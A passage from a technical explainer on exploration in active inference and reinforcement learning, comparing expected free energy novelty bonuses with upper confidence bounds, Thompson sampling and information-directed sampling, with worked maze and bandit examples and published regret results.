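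These priors are deliberately extreme, and Leike and Hutter describe their results as concerning unlucky or adversarial choices of prior. AIXI's prior depends on a choice of reference computer, and they note that nobody has found a natural choice that would exclude the bad cases. The theorem shows that optimal planning alone can't guarantee exploration, because the agent judges the value of trying something new using beliefs that only trying it could correct. It doesn't show that a typical Bayesian planner behaves dogmatically.

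Leike and Hutter mention a separate exploration component as one way to reduce the problem. An agent with one would sometimes depart from the policy and learn that it isn't punished for doing so. But if the punishing environment were the real one, the agent would lose every later reward the first time it explored.

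## How does a value on information change what the agent does?

The separate exploration component that Leike and Hutter mention can be as simple as one more term in the agent's score, and expected free energy has such a term. In the safe-versus-risky maze, the relevant part of that term is novelty, the information the rat expects to gain about how often the right arm gives a reward. The rat now compares the arms by expected utility plus novelty, so the arm it has never visited scores higher than it would on expected utility alone.

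Unlike Bayes risk, the credit depends on how much the rat already knows. It shrinks as the rat gains experience, so expected utility comes to determine the rat's choices. But the rat starts exploring only if the credit outweighs what it gives up by making the visit.

### What one visit is worth

Kandemir and Çelikok quote an exact formula for novelty, due to Lu and Van Roy, when the agent keeps a count for each possible result. If the counts are $\alpha_i$, their total is $\alpha_0$ and the estimated probabilities are $p_i=\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, then

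$$\text{novelty}=\sum_i p_i\big[\psi(\alpha_i+1)-\ln\alpha_i\big]-\big[\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\ln\alpha_0\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. The rat starts with a count of 0.25 for a reward and 0.25 for an empty arm, so the formula gives

$$1.159-0.730=0.429\text{ nats}.$$

The same number comes from comparing two entropies. At even odds, the result of a visit has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the rat knew the arm's true reward rate, the average entropy would be 0.26 nats, because counts this small imply that the arm probably gives a reward nearly always or nearly never. The difference, 0.43 nats, is how much the rat should expect to learn from one visit.

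The right arm is therefore worth 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 to the curious rat, and the left arm is still worth 2. A rat that looks one trial ahead and always takes the better score goes left, just as it did without novelty. Greater ignorance wouldn't change this, because an observation with two possible results provides at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is less than the shortfall of 1. Longer fixed plans don't help either, because on each further visit to the right arm the rat gives up another unit and learns less than on the visit before.

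The exact term does change the rat's choice in closer cases. It lowers the estimate at which the rat prefers the right arm from 0.67 to about 0.60. It also leads a rat that uses contingent plans and has two trials left to try the right arm. By expected utility alone, trying the right arm and then settling is worth 3.5, and staying left is worth 4. Adding novelty on each visit raises the value of trying the right arm to 4.02.

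Novelty has a larger effect if the rat chooses with some randomness. Under the standard settings of Schwartenbeck and colleagues, the published formulas imply that a rat goes right on about 2 per cent of first trials without novelty and about 9 per cent with the exact novelty term. Over 32 trials, the term raises the chance of visiting the right arm at least once from 44 to 96 per cent.

### The approximation and the simulated rat

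The curious agent in the simulations explored much more than this and very strongly preferred the right arm at the start. The published methods define novelty exactly, replace the true beliefs with approximate ones, and give no closed formula for the value the program computed.

The simulations used routines from SPM, a software package for neuroscience. Da Costa and colleagues describe how one SPM routine computes novelty. It replaces $\psi(x)$ with $\ln x-1/(2x)$, which is accurate for large counts. In the exact formula, $\psi(x+1)$ then becomes $\ln x+1/(2x)$, the logarithms cancel, and what remains is

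$$\text{novelty}\approx\frac12\sum_i p_i\left(\frac1{\alpha_i}-\frac1{\alpha_0}\right)=\frac{1}{2\alpha_0}$$

for two possible results. The table compares the two versions for a rat that adds a whole count after each visit and finds a reward half the time.

| Visits to the right arm | Exact novelty, in nats | Approximate novelty, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
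| 10 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The approximation is good after a few visits but poor before the first one, when the rat decides whether to explore. It assigns the unvisited arm 1 nat of information, which is more than one observation with two possible results can convey.

With the approximate term, the right arm is worth 2, the same as the left. The rat would then go right on half of its first trials, which is still less often than in the simulations, where it very strongly preferred that arm. If the rest of the score followed the published formula, the simulated agent must have given the unvisited arm more than 1 nat of credit. Its early exploration is therefore evidence about an agent with a large bonus for unfamiliar options. An agent with these preferences that valued information at its exact amount in nats would usually have gone left.

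### Information against preferences

The choice depends on the size of the information term relative to the agent's preferences. Lever B offered an information gain of 0.37 nats, less than the right arm offers the rat, but the agent chose it because it added only 0.22 nats of Bayes risk. For the rat, going right adds 1 nat. If we multiply all the rat's utilities by 0.4, going right adds only 0.4 nats, and the rat chooses the right arm on the first trial, although its beliefs and its ranking of the outcomes are unchanged. If it finds a reward, it stays with that arm. If it finds the arm empty, its estimate of the chance of reward there falls to one in six, the remaining novelty of 0.19 nats is too small to offset the added risk, and it goes left from then on.

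*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* gives a compact version of this trade-off. When levers rarely change, its approximate agent prefers the lever with the highest value of

$$2\lambda\mu+\frac{1}{2\nu},$$

where $\mu$ is the lever's estimated pay rate, $\nu$ is the total count for that lever and $\lambda$ is the strength of the agent's preferences. Suppose one lever is thoroughly familiar, and another has a total count of 2 and an estimated rate lower by 0.1. The unfamiliar lever earns a bonus of 0.25 and loses $0.2\lambda$, so the agent tries it if $\lambda$ is below 1.25.

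The bonus does not depend on how many choices remain. A rat on its last trial gets the same bonus for visiting the right arm as a rat with 1,000 trials ahead of it, although only the second can use what it learns. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts the same amount of exploration however many choices remain, while people in experiments explore more when they have longer to benefit.

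Animals also seek some information that they can't use, which supports giving information a separate value. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe experiments in which pigeons preferred an option that gave two food pellets on average to one that always gave three, if the first option came with an early signal of how many pellets were coming. The signal could not change what the pigeon got, so an agent that maximised expected pellets would ignore it, however far ahead it planned. A bonus for information predicts the preference, but so does the simpler idea that animals enjoy anticipating a reward, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

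An additive bonus fits the results of a study of monkeys less well. The monkeys' preference for the informative option grew with the amount of water at stake, whereas a fixed bonus should produce the same preference at every amount. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reproduced the pattern by also making the simulated agent's choices less random when more reward was on offer. Their explanation may be correct, but it does not follow from the additive bonus alone.

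### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Most exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning are openly presented as additions to the agent's objective. By contrast, advocates of active inference have claimed that the information term in expected free energy follows from the same principle that governs perception.

In perception, the agent minimises variational free energy,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s)-\ln p(o,s)\big]\;\ge\;-\ln p(o).$$

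Free energy is never smaller than the surprise of an observation, so reducing it limits surprise. The usual argument for expected free energy extends this to planning. If everything about a living thing changes to reduce free energy, its choice of plans must do so too, and the only belief it can consistently hold about its own behaviour is that it will pick plans with low free energy in the future. Since it has not yet made the future observations, it averages free energy over the ones it might make.

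Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the premise and dispute the last step. They extend the formula directly, by keeping its terms and averaging over predicted observations, and call the result the free energy of the future:

$$\text{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a version of the agent's model that favours preferred outcomes. This formula uses the agent's belief after the observation, whereas expected free energy uses the belief before it, $\ln q(s\mid\pi)$. Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into a term for how well $\tilde p$ predicts observations and a term for how far the agent's belief will move, which is the information gain. Information gain has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises the total should avoid learning, much as the complexity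 penalty in perception discourages an agent from changing its beliefs more than the evidence requires.

How strong this penalty is depends on how preferences enter $\tilde p$. Suppose we build $\tilde p$ as expected free energy does, by combining the preferences $C(o)$ with the agent's ordinary belief $q(s\mid o,\pi)$. The two beliefs in the formula then cancel:

$$\text{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln C(o)\big].$$

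This quantity, the Bayes risk, is 0.98 nats for lever A and 1.20 nats for lever B, so the agent chooses A. On this construction, directly extending free energy into the future gives an agent that minimises only risk and neither seeks nor avoids information.

Millidge and colleagues also show that expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus expected information gain. They conclude that the curiosity in expected free energy is built into its definition. Subtracting the information gain also removes the guarantee that justified minimising free energy. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, but expected free energy is usually a lower bound, and an agent can reduce a lower bound without reducing surprise. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a separate derivation, in which averaging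 the free energy of future observations does not give the standard definition without a further approximation.

None of this makes the information term less useful, as Millidge and colleagues say themselves. They propose a replacement with what they consider a better foundation, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers:

$$\text{FEEF}(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

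This objective becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can use it both to perceive and to plan. It contains the same information-gain term as expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues infer that the two produce identical epistemic behaviour. But the new objective also rewards random outcomes. With the same $\tilde p$ as before, it reduces to outcome KL risk, which is 0.31 nats for lever A and 0.51 for lever B, so the agent goes back to lever A. The reward for random outcomes favours A by almost as much as information gain favours B, so A's lower Bayes risk decides the choice.

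Friston and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on the three-ball puzzle, say that expected free energy supports optimal behaviour in the senses of both Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design. On this view, the agent gathers information as a good experimenter would, but weighs it against its preferences over outcomes. This gives defenders of expected free energy a reason to include both terms in the score, but it doesn't show that free energy minimisation requires them or determine how many units of utility a nat is worth.

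Champion and colleagues find a problem one step earlier, since the literature has no agreed definition from which the other forms of expected free energy follow. They separate the agent's forecast of the future from its target, and look for a definition that yields all four common forms:

- state KL risk plus ambiguity
- outcome KL risk plus ambiguity
- Bayes risk minus information gain
- expected energy minus the entropy of future states, where expected energy measures how poorly the forecast fits the target.

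One set of assumptions yields all four forms, but it restricts which outcomes the agent can prefer, as with the unreliable thermometer, and its defining formula has no known justification. Another set starts from a formula that has a justification, but yields only state KL risk plus ambiguity and the form with expected energy and entropy. Neither form explicitly subtracts information gain. Avoiding ambiguity is also a different incentive from seeking information gain, since a place where the agent already knows exactly what it will see has no ambiguity, but the agent learns nothing there.

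### Building curiosity into the model

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, published in June 2026, answers part of this criticism. It shows that an agent can plan by minimising a variational free energy if its model includes some extra factors, which the paper calls epistemic priors. One favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would teach the agent about its parameters:

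$$\tilde p(o,s)\propto\exp\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)\big]\Big).$$

With these factors in place, the free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which penalises the agent for moving its beliefs away from its model.

The derivation treats planning and perception as the same kind of calculation and lets the agent use standard methods of approximate inference. But the priors were constructed to produce expected free energy, as the paper states. They are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference produces, whereas a prior normally describes what an agent assumes before inference. The program therefore has to search for beliefs and priors that agree with each other, and this search converged in every environment tested. Millidge and colleagues' point about construction still applies, but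 the curiosity now enters through the model rather than the objective.

Across 200 runs of a T-maze with a cue, the agent with epistemic priors checked the cue and found the reward every time. Two comparison agents without these priors never checked the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of runs.

The second test offered a safe exit worth 0.33 and two goals, one worth 1 and the other −1. A cue showed which goal was which, and the agent had to adjust to where it had landed as it moved towards a goal.

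| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Expected free energy with fixed plans | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for chance events | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |
| No epistemic priors, uncorrected | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

The agent in the bottom row took the safe exit every time, like the rat in the left arm. The agent with fixed plans did value information but still ignored the cue in a third of runs because its score left out the benefit of reacting to what it saw.

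The paper describes the epistemic priors as necessary for reliable information-seeking. This is true only of planners that choose later actions based on their location rather than their beliefs, as the two agents without the priors do. In a third test, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the corrected agent succeeded in 89 per cent of runs with or without the priors. It came across the key and door while moving around, so it had little need to seek information separately.

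### Other ways to reward the unknown

Several older methods solve the rat's problem without free energy. The upper confidence bound method scores each option by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent acts as if each option were about as good as it could plausibly be. Under the rat's starting beliefs, the right arm has an average utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.45. Adding even half a standard deviation raises its score to 2.22, so the rat goes right.

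Many versions let the bonus grow slowly with time. Suppose the rat multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ on trial $t$. The bonus is zero on trial 1, so the rat goes left, but it goes right on trial 2. If it finds the arm empty, the average utility falls to −1 and the standard deviation to 1.41. The rat then goes left until trial 10, when

$$-1+1.41\sqrt{2\ln 10}\approx 2.03$$

is just above 2, and tries again. If that visit also fails, it waits until about trial 515. Novelty has no such mechanism, because the credit for an arm stays the same while the rat stays away.

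With Thompson sampling, the rat draws a possible reward rate for the right arm from its beliefs on each trial and goes right if the draw is above 2/3. Its starting beliefs give this a probability of 0.43, so on average it first visits the right arm on its second or third trial. A reward raises the probability to 0.80. An empty arm lowers it to 0.06, so the rat still returns about once in 16 trials after an unlucky start. A rat with 250 results of each kind almost never draws a rate above 2/3, so it stays left, whereas the noisy rat in the simulations would keep visiting the right arm.

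Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, compares the cost of a choice with what it reveals about the best option. The agent picks the probabilities of its actions to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret on this trial})^2}{\text{expected information about which option is best}}.$$

By the rat's own beliefs, going left has an expected regret of 0.68, since the right arm might be much better, and going right has an expected regret of 1.68. A visit to the right arm yields 0.32 nats about which arm is better, and a visit to the left arm yields none. If the rat goes right with probability $x$, the ratio is

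$$\frac{(0.68+x)^2}{0.32\,x},$$

which is smallest when $x=0.68$. After one empty visit the best value of $x$ is only 0.018, and after one reward it is 1. Always going left would make the ratio infinite, because the rat would be accepting regret and learning nothing in return. The formula rules out the trap directly, for as long as the rat thinks the right arm might be better.

The table below compares the methods for a rat that adds a whole count after each visit. In the rows for Bayes risk and novelty, the rat looks one trial ahead and always takes the option with the better score.

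| Method | Goes right before any visit | Goes right after one empty visit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | Never | Never |
| Bayes risk with exact novelty | Never | Never |
| Bayes risk with approximate novelty | Tie | Never |
| Upper confidence bound, growing bonus | From trial 2 | On trial 10 |
| Thompson sampling | 43% of trials | 6% of trials |
| Information-directed sampling | 68% of trials | 2% of trials |

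If we multiply every utility by ten, the last three rows stay the same. The confidence bonus is in units of utility, Thompson sampling depends only on which arm is better in the sampled world, and the ratio in information-directed sampling grows by the same factor for every choice. Expected free energy adds nats to utilities, so multiplying by ten leaves the novelty at 0.43 but raises the shortfall to 10. A designer who wants such an agent to explore must therefore set the scale of its preferences relative to the value of information.

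Like novelty, the three older methods don't account for how many trials remain. On its last trial, a rat that uses Thompson sampling and has never visited the right arm still goes there 43 per cent of the time, although it will have no later trial in which to use what it learns.

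## When does a value on information fail to produce useful exploration?

Exact novelty is too small to send the rat to the right arm, but weaker preferences would solve that problem. Other failures are harder to fix by tuning. In some models every action is equally informative, so changing the weight on information cannot affect the choice. A bonus can also shrink faster than the agent's errors, or reward observations that are useless to the agent.

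### When every action is equally informative

Engineers often model vehicles and machines as linear Gaussian systems. The next state is a linear function of the current state plus Gaussian noise, and each sensor reading is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, prove that for these systems expected free energy differs from outcome KL risk only by a constant.

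The proof starts from expected free energy written as outcome KL risk plus ambiguity. Ambiguity comes only from sensor noise here, and the entropy of Gaussian noise depends only on its variance $R$:

$$H\big[p(o\mid s)\big]=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e R).$$

Neither the state nor the action appears on the right-hand side. If the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, every plan has the same ambiguity, so the agent ranks plans by KL risk alone. The argument also works with several sensors and doesn't depend on how the state moves, as long as the readings stay linear and Gaussian.

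When an action simply pushes the state by a chosen amount, the information gain is constant too. If the agent's belief about its position has variance $V$ before a reading, the reading yields

$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{V}{R}\Big)$$

nats. A push of ten units moves the centre of the belief but leaves $V$ unchanged, so the agent expects to learn the same amount wherever it goes. This affects any score that adds a bonus for information about the state, not just expected free energy.

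Koudahl and colleagues also tested actions that multiply the state. Their agent believes it is near position 1 on each of two axes and prefers readings near 3. The table gives their results in nats.

| Action | Bayes risk | Information gain | Outcome KL risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep position | 5.27 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 4.17 |
| Double it | 5.27 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 3.48 |
| Triple it | 6.60 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 4.21 |
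| Quadruple it | 9.27 | 2.89 | 3.54 | 6.38 |

An agent that reduces to KL control can still seek information, because KL risk already includes the full credit for information gain when ambiguity is constant. The first two actions have the same Bayes risk, and the agent prefers the second only because it yields 0.69 nats more information. The last two columns always differ by 2.84, and Koudahl and colleagues conclude that the agent has no drive to explore, which is too strong for this case.

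This information is of doubtful value, though. Doubling the position also doubles the agent's error about it. The agent's belief then has a variance of 5 before the reading and 0.83 afterwards, compared with 2 and 0.67 if it stays where it is. It learns more only because it first made itself more uncertain, and it ends up less sure of its position. Imprecise movements have a similar effect. In another of these experiments, a push with extra noise yielded 1.61 nats of information and a cleaner one yielded 1.39.

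The proof concerns information about hidden states in a system whose parameters the agent already knows, so it doesn't cover the cautious controller, which doesn't know the strength $b$ of its own input. When the variance of $b$ is 9, an input of −1 yields 1.15 nats of information about $b$, while the cautious input of −0.10 yields only 0.04. Valuing novelty would therefore push this controller towards stronger inputs if the weight on novelty were large enough to outweigh the extra expected loss.

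### Sensors that work better in some places

Sensor noise can change as an agent moves, because a camera works poorly in the dark and a radio signal fades with distance. Corva replaces the convenient assumption of constant noise with a noise variance that depends on the agent's position, and keeps the rest of the linear Gaussian model. Information gain then varies between actions again, as it did for the sensor that yielded 0.55 nats in one place and 0.17 in another.

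Corva proves that no model with noise levels fixed in advance can reproduce such an agent's beliefs. For a single sensor, the variance of the belief after a reading satisfies

$$\frac{1}{V_{\text{after}}}=\frac{1}{V_{\text{before}}}+\frac1R.$$

A reading reduces a variance of 2 to 0.67 where $R$ is 1, but only to 1.43 where $R$ is 5. A fixed model cannot match the agent in both places, because it would need a noise variance of both 1 and 5 at the same step. The agent's actions therefore affect how much it will know as well as where it will be, which gives Feldbaum's controller a reason to probe.

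The theorem requires that the agent can reach places with different noise levels and that its sensors don't duplicate one another. With one sensor, these conditions are enough to make information gain depend on the action. With several, one sensor can get worse as another improves. Corva constructs a case in which every action yields exactly 0.55 nats of information, although the agent learns different things from each action. Any small change would upset this balance. The theorem also concerns an agent that approximates its beliefs as Gaussian, using the noise level at its predicted position. Corva leaves open whether the same is true with exact beliefs.

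Even when the information term can affect the choice, it may be too small to change it. In one version of Corva's maze, the cue lies away from the route to the arm where the agent expects the reward. The agent values the cue at 1.72 nats and the arm at 4.49 nats. It looks only one step ahead, so it heads for the arm.

### A bonus that shrinks too fast

A designer could answer Corva's example by giving information more weight, but Kandemir and Çelikok prove that no fixed weight on novelty is large enough for every problem. This is because novelty falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ visits, while the typical error in an estimate falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$.

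For a lever that pays about half the time, novelty after $n$ pulls is close to $1/(2n)$ nats, and the observed pay rate typically differs from the true rate by $0.5/\sqrt n$. Suppose the agent values each nat as much as ten payouts. The last column of the table shows an alternative bonus based on the square root of novelty.

| Pulls | Ten times novelty | Typical error | Twice the square root of novelty |
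|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.141 |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

For the first 100 pulls, the novelty bonus is larger than a typical error, so it usually makes up for bad luck. After that it is too small to do so. Suppose the agent also has a familiar lever that it knows pays 50 per cent of the time, and the uncertain lever actually pays 51 per cent of the time. There is about a 17 per cent chance that the uncertain lever pays fewer than 195 times in its first 400 pulls. Its observed rate plus the bonus is then below 50 per cent, so an agent that always picks the lever with the higher score will have switched to the familiar one by then.

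The agent never returns, because neither the estimate nor the bonus changes while it stays away. The bonus made the agent get stuck later than the rat did, but didn't prevent it. The agent loses 0.01 payouts per pull, or 10,000 over a million pulls.

A larger weight $\lambda$ on novelty only postpones the problem. The bonus drops below the typical error after about $\lambda^2$ pulls, and by then the agent can still misjudge which of two levers pays more if their pay rates are close enough. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for every fixed weight and prior, there is a problem with four states and two actions on which, with probability at least 1/24, the agent takes the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly. The limit on best actions grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$ when the weight is large.

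A designer who knows how long the agent will run can set the weight on novelty accordingly. That weight must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes to keep regret near that square root, unless the prior is extremely optimistic. A hundred times as many episodes would therefore require a weight about ten times as large. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, the regret guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for active inference also requires the weight on curiosity to exceed a threshold that depends on the problem.

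This failure also occurs outside active inference. The theorem covers bonuses proportional to novelty raised to any power above one half, up to and including one. Kandemir and Çelikok apply it to tabular versions of two popular deep reinforcement learning methods, which reward information gain and disagreement among several learned models. They find the same mismatch in Gaussian processes, a standard way to learn an unknown curve, where the information from an observation is at most proportional to the square of the agent's uncertainty. The upper confidence bound method avoids the problem because its bonus is proportional to the uncertainty itself.

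The theorem describes a worst case, and regret isn't the only standard. Kandemir and Çelikok note that in 2009 J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng studied a bonus that falls as $1/n$. Kolter and Ng found that an agent using this bonus can fail to find a nearly optimal policy but comes close to what an optimal Bayesian planner would do. These findings are consistent because such a planner can also rightly stop learning when the expected benefit is too small, as the rat with a discount factor of 0.9 does after one empty visit.

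### Randomness doesn't solve the problem

Choosing with some randomness prevents active inference agents from abandoning an action completely, but Kandemir and Çelikok prove that their regret still grows linearly, as it does for control as inference. If $\beta$ is the precision of the choice rule, the agent takes every action, good or bad, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{e^{-\beta r_0 H}}{A},$$

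where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $r_0$ is an optimistic reward built into the agent's prior. This probability never falls, so the agent keeps making known mistakes, like the rat with a fixed $\kappa$.

The guaranteed probability depends heavily on the precision $\beta$. With two actions, two steps and $r_0=2$, it is about 0.9 per cent when $\beta$ is 1, but only one in a billion when $\beta$ is 5, which is too small a guarantee to be useful for any realistic run. Raising the precision also creates a different danger, because it reduces the value of a nat relative to reward. The agent comes closer to always taking the action with the best score while giving less weight to information, and it can then abandon the best action as the greedy agent does. Kandemir and Çelikok prove this kind of abandonment for greedy agents that value only novelty,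 but not for an agent that also values information about hidden states.

### Taking the square root

The repair is to use the square root of novelty. Novelty behaves like a variance, whereas an error behaves like a standard deviation. Kandemir and Çelikok make the connection exact. If $f$ is the value of each possible result of an action, then the variance of the agent's belief about the average value satisfies

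$$\text{variance}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(\max f-\min f)^2\times\text{novelty}.$$

For a lever whose payout is worth 1, the right-hand side is about $1/(4n)$. Its square root is $0.5/\sqrt n$, the typical error in the table.

The corrected agent, which Kandemir and Çelikok call calibrated active inference, adds a bonus whose main part is

$$2\,(\max V-\min V)\sqrt{\ell\times\text{novelty}}.$$

Here $V$ is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from each possible next state, and $\ell$ is a factor that grows logarithmically to protect against unlucky outcomes over many visits. The agent also drops the term for information about hidden states and always takes the action with the best score. Multiplying all rewards by ten now multiplies the bonus by ten, so there is no need to choose how much utility one nat is worth.

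The exponent can't be much lower than one half either. Below one half, the bonus shrinks so slowly that the agent keeps checking actions it has good reason to reject. For an exponent of one quarter and a fixed weight, Kandemir and Çelikok give problems on which regret grows at least as fast as the number of episodes raised to the power of three quarters.

Calibrated active inference has regret of order

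$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\Gamma XAT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and provided that $T$ is large enough. $T$ is the total number of steps, $X$ is the number of states the agent distinguishes, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that one action in one state can lead to. A run a hundred times as long therefore has a limit only about ten times as high, and the average loss per step approaches zero. This assumes that the agent doesn't lump together states that behave differently. If it does, the limit includes an extra loss for every episode.

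Kandemir and Çelikok compare this agent with Bayes-UCBVI, a method that gives each action a value near the top of the range its beliefs allow. The limit for Bayes-UCBVI doesn't contain $\Gamma$, so it is ten times lower if an action can lead to 100 states. The limits differ because novelty counts uncertainty about everything that might happen next. If an action leads to one of 100 equally good rooms, novelty includes uncertainty about which room comes next, which Bayes-UCBVI can ignore. Both limits are guarantees rather than measured performance, so they don't prove that the information-based agent learns more slowly. They do show that, for a fixed goal, calibration gives it no better guarantee than existing methods have.

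### Goals chosen from the agent's own data

The broader measure has an advantage when the goal changes in response to what the agent has seen. Suppose an action has 100 equally likely results and the agent has taken it 100 times. About 37 of the results will not have occurred. Someone who sees this record can then set a goal that rewards exactly those 37. The action is worth 0.37 under the new goal, even though none of the 100 attempts produced a result that the goal rewards.

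If the goal had been fixed beforehand, 100 failures would be good evidence that the action was worth less than about 0.05. An agent that reasons as if it had been would reject the action for an alternative worth 0.2. While the agent keeps rejecting the action, its record doesn't change, so it will make the same mistake the next time it has that goal. A suitably scaled novelty bonus protects against this because it covers uncertainty about all 100 results together, whatever their values.

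Kandemir and Çelikok prove that calibrated active inference can have lower regret than Bayes-UCBVI when an adversary sees the agent's data and then announces a goal before each episode. In these problems, the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost linearly, at least as fast as the number of episodes divided by its logarithm. The regret of calibrated active inference, with a prior that treats all next states alike, grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. The two methods differ in their priors as well as their bonuses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

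An agent that sets its own goals from its experience can create the same problem without an adversary. One example is an animal whose target for some bodily quantity shifts with its history. Kandemir and Çelikok show that Bayes-UCBVI can abandon good actions under a rule that uses only the agent's own data, while calibrated active inference stays optimistic under any rule.

The drawback of this protection is that, on some problems with $S$ states where the adversary also chooses where each episode starts, regret is about $\sqrt S$ times as large as for a fixed goal. An agent that treats past goals as evidence about the world could reduce this factor to about $S^{1/4}$. With 10,000 states, the factors are 100 and 10. An active inference agent can't reduce the factor this way, because it treats its preferences as given and doesn't learn from them. Older methods that limit the total error in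 the predicted probabilities offer the same kind of protection without information theory.

### Novel observations that don't matter

An agent can also place too much value on information. In a standard example from reinforcement learning, the "noisy TV", a curious agent stops in front of a screen of random static because it can never predict the next image.

Expected free energy can also reward an agent for watching a fair coin whose odds it already knows. The coin has no epistemic value in the lever example, but it does if the modeller treats the face that lands upwards as a hidden state. The agent is then uncertain about that state before looking and certain afterwards, so every toss has an epistemic value of 0.69 nats, even though its result doesn't help predict the next one.

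Kandemir and Çelikok find the same problem when an agent can see exactly where it is. The information it expects to gain about its next state then equals the entropy of that state. An action that leads at random to one of $J$ places therefore earns up to $\ln J$ nats, while an action with a certain result earns none. If the second action gives $\Delta$ more reward, the agent still prefers the first whenever

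$$\beta\Delta<\ln J.$$

With 100 places, finding out where it lands yields $\ln J = 4.6$ nats, so an agent that values a unit of reward at 4 nats would give up a whole unit every time to find out. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that regret grows linearly for an agent that already knows every probability and reward, so more experience can't help. This fault comes from active inference's term for hidden states. The novelty term would be zero in the same problem, because the agent has no parameters left to learn.

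A related weakness of novelty is that it includes information the agent can't use. Suppose one action leads to a shelf of unread books and another leads to food. Each book is different, so opening one teaches the agent something about which books are on the shelf, but none of them affects what it should do next.

In Kandemir and Çelikok's version, the agent groups many detailed observations into a few relevant states. It knows how those states work and what rewards they bring, but not how often each detailed observation occurs. It takes a worse action because that action keeps producing observations it hasn't seen before. The regret grows linearly if the number of possible observations is more than about twice the number of episodes. With fewer, the agent eventually runs out of new observations. The theorem also requires the better action's advantage to be less than 0.09 nats, because an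 agent with strong preferences would choose the better action instead.

Any bonus that rewards all learning equally can have this problem, whether or not the agent minimises expected free energy. Taking the square root doesn't make the information relevant. Information-directed sampling avoids this particular distraction because it counts only information about which option is best, and the books provide none.

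Removing the detailed observations from the model can also fail. Kandemir and Çelikok consider agents that group observations and choose the grouping whose labels they can best predict. A crude grouping can merge two situations that call for different actions and still score well, because it has fewer distinctions to predict. An agent acting on that grouping collects data that can't reveal the mistake, so its regret grows linearly whatever exploration rule it uses. Kandemir and Çelikok show that an existing method, GOLF, avoids this problem by judging each grouping on how well it predicts reward. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

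### Two food sources

Sometimes the most informative place is also the most comfortable one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* describes simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores up to 15, and an agent with no energy dies. A full source has an 80 per cent chance of staying full at the next step, and an empty one has a 20 per cent chance of refilling. An agent can tell whether a source contains food only by standing on it.

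The active inference agents have no preference about where they are or how much energy they have, except that they avoid running out. The experiment compares them with agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle, which act to keep a wide variety of future actions possible. The maximum occupancy agents have no preferred states and place no value on information, but they avoid death because a dead agent has no choices left.

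The most precise active inference agents lived longest, for about 4,900 steps on average, but they spent 99.8 per cent of their time at one food source. The least precise lived for about 540 steps and usually visited both sources. Among agents with similar lifespans and similar randomness in their choices, occupancy agents travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and active inference agents 3.8 times. No setting of the precision made the active inference agents travel as often as the occupancy agents.

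A single source satisfies both parts of the active inference score because it keeps the agent alive and has low ambiguity. The agent receives one signal about each source, and that signal is pure noise unless the agent is at the source. Ambiguity is therefore 1.39 nats in the open and 0.69 nats at either source, so minimising it leads the agent to food but gives it no reason to check the source it has neglected.

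Scoring information gain directly would also favour staying. Because the food comes and goes, each further look at the same source yields 0.50 nats. The other corner is eight moves away, and a visit there yields 0.69 nats on arrival, because a source the agent hasn't seen for a while is about equally likely to be full or empty. In the same eight steps, the agent could gain about 4 nats by staying.

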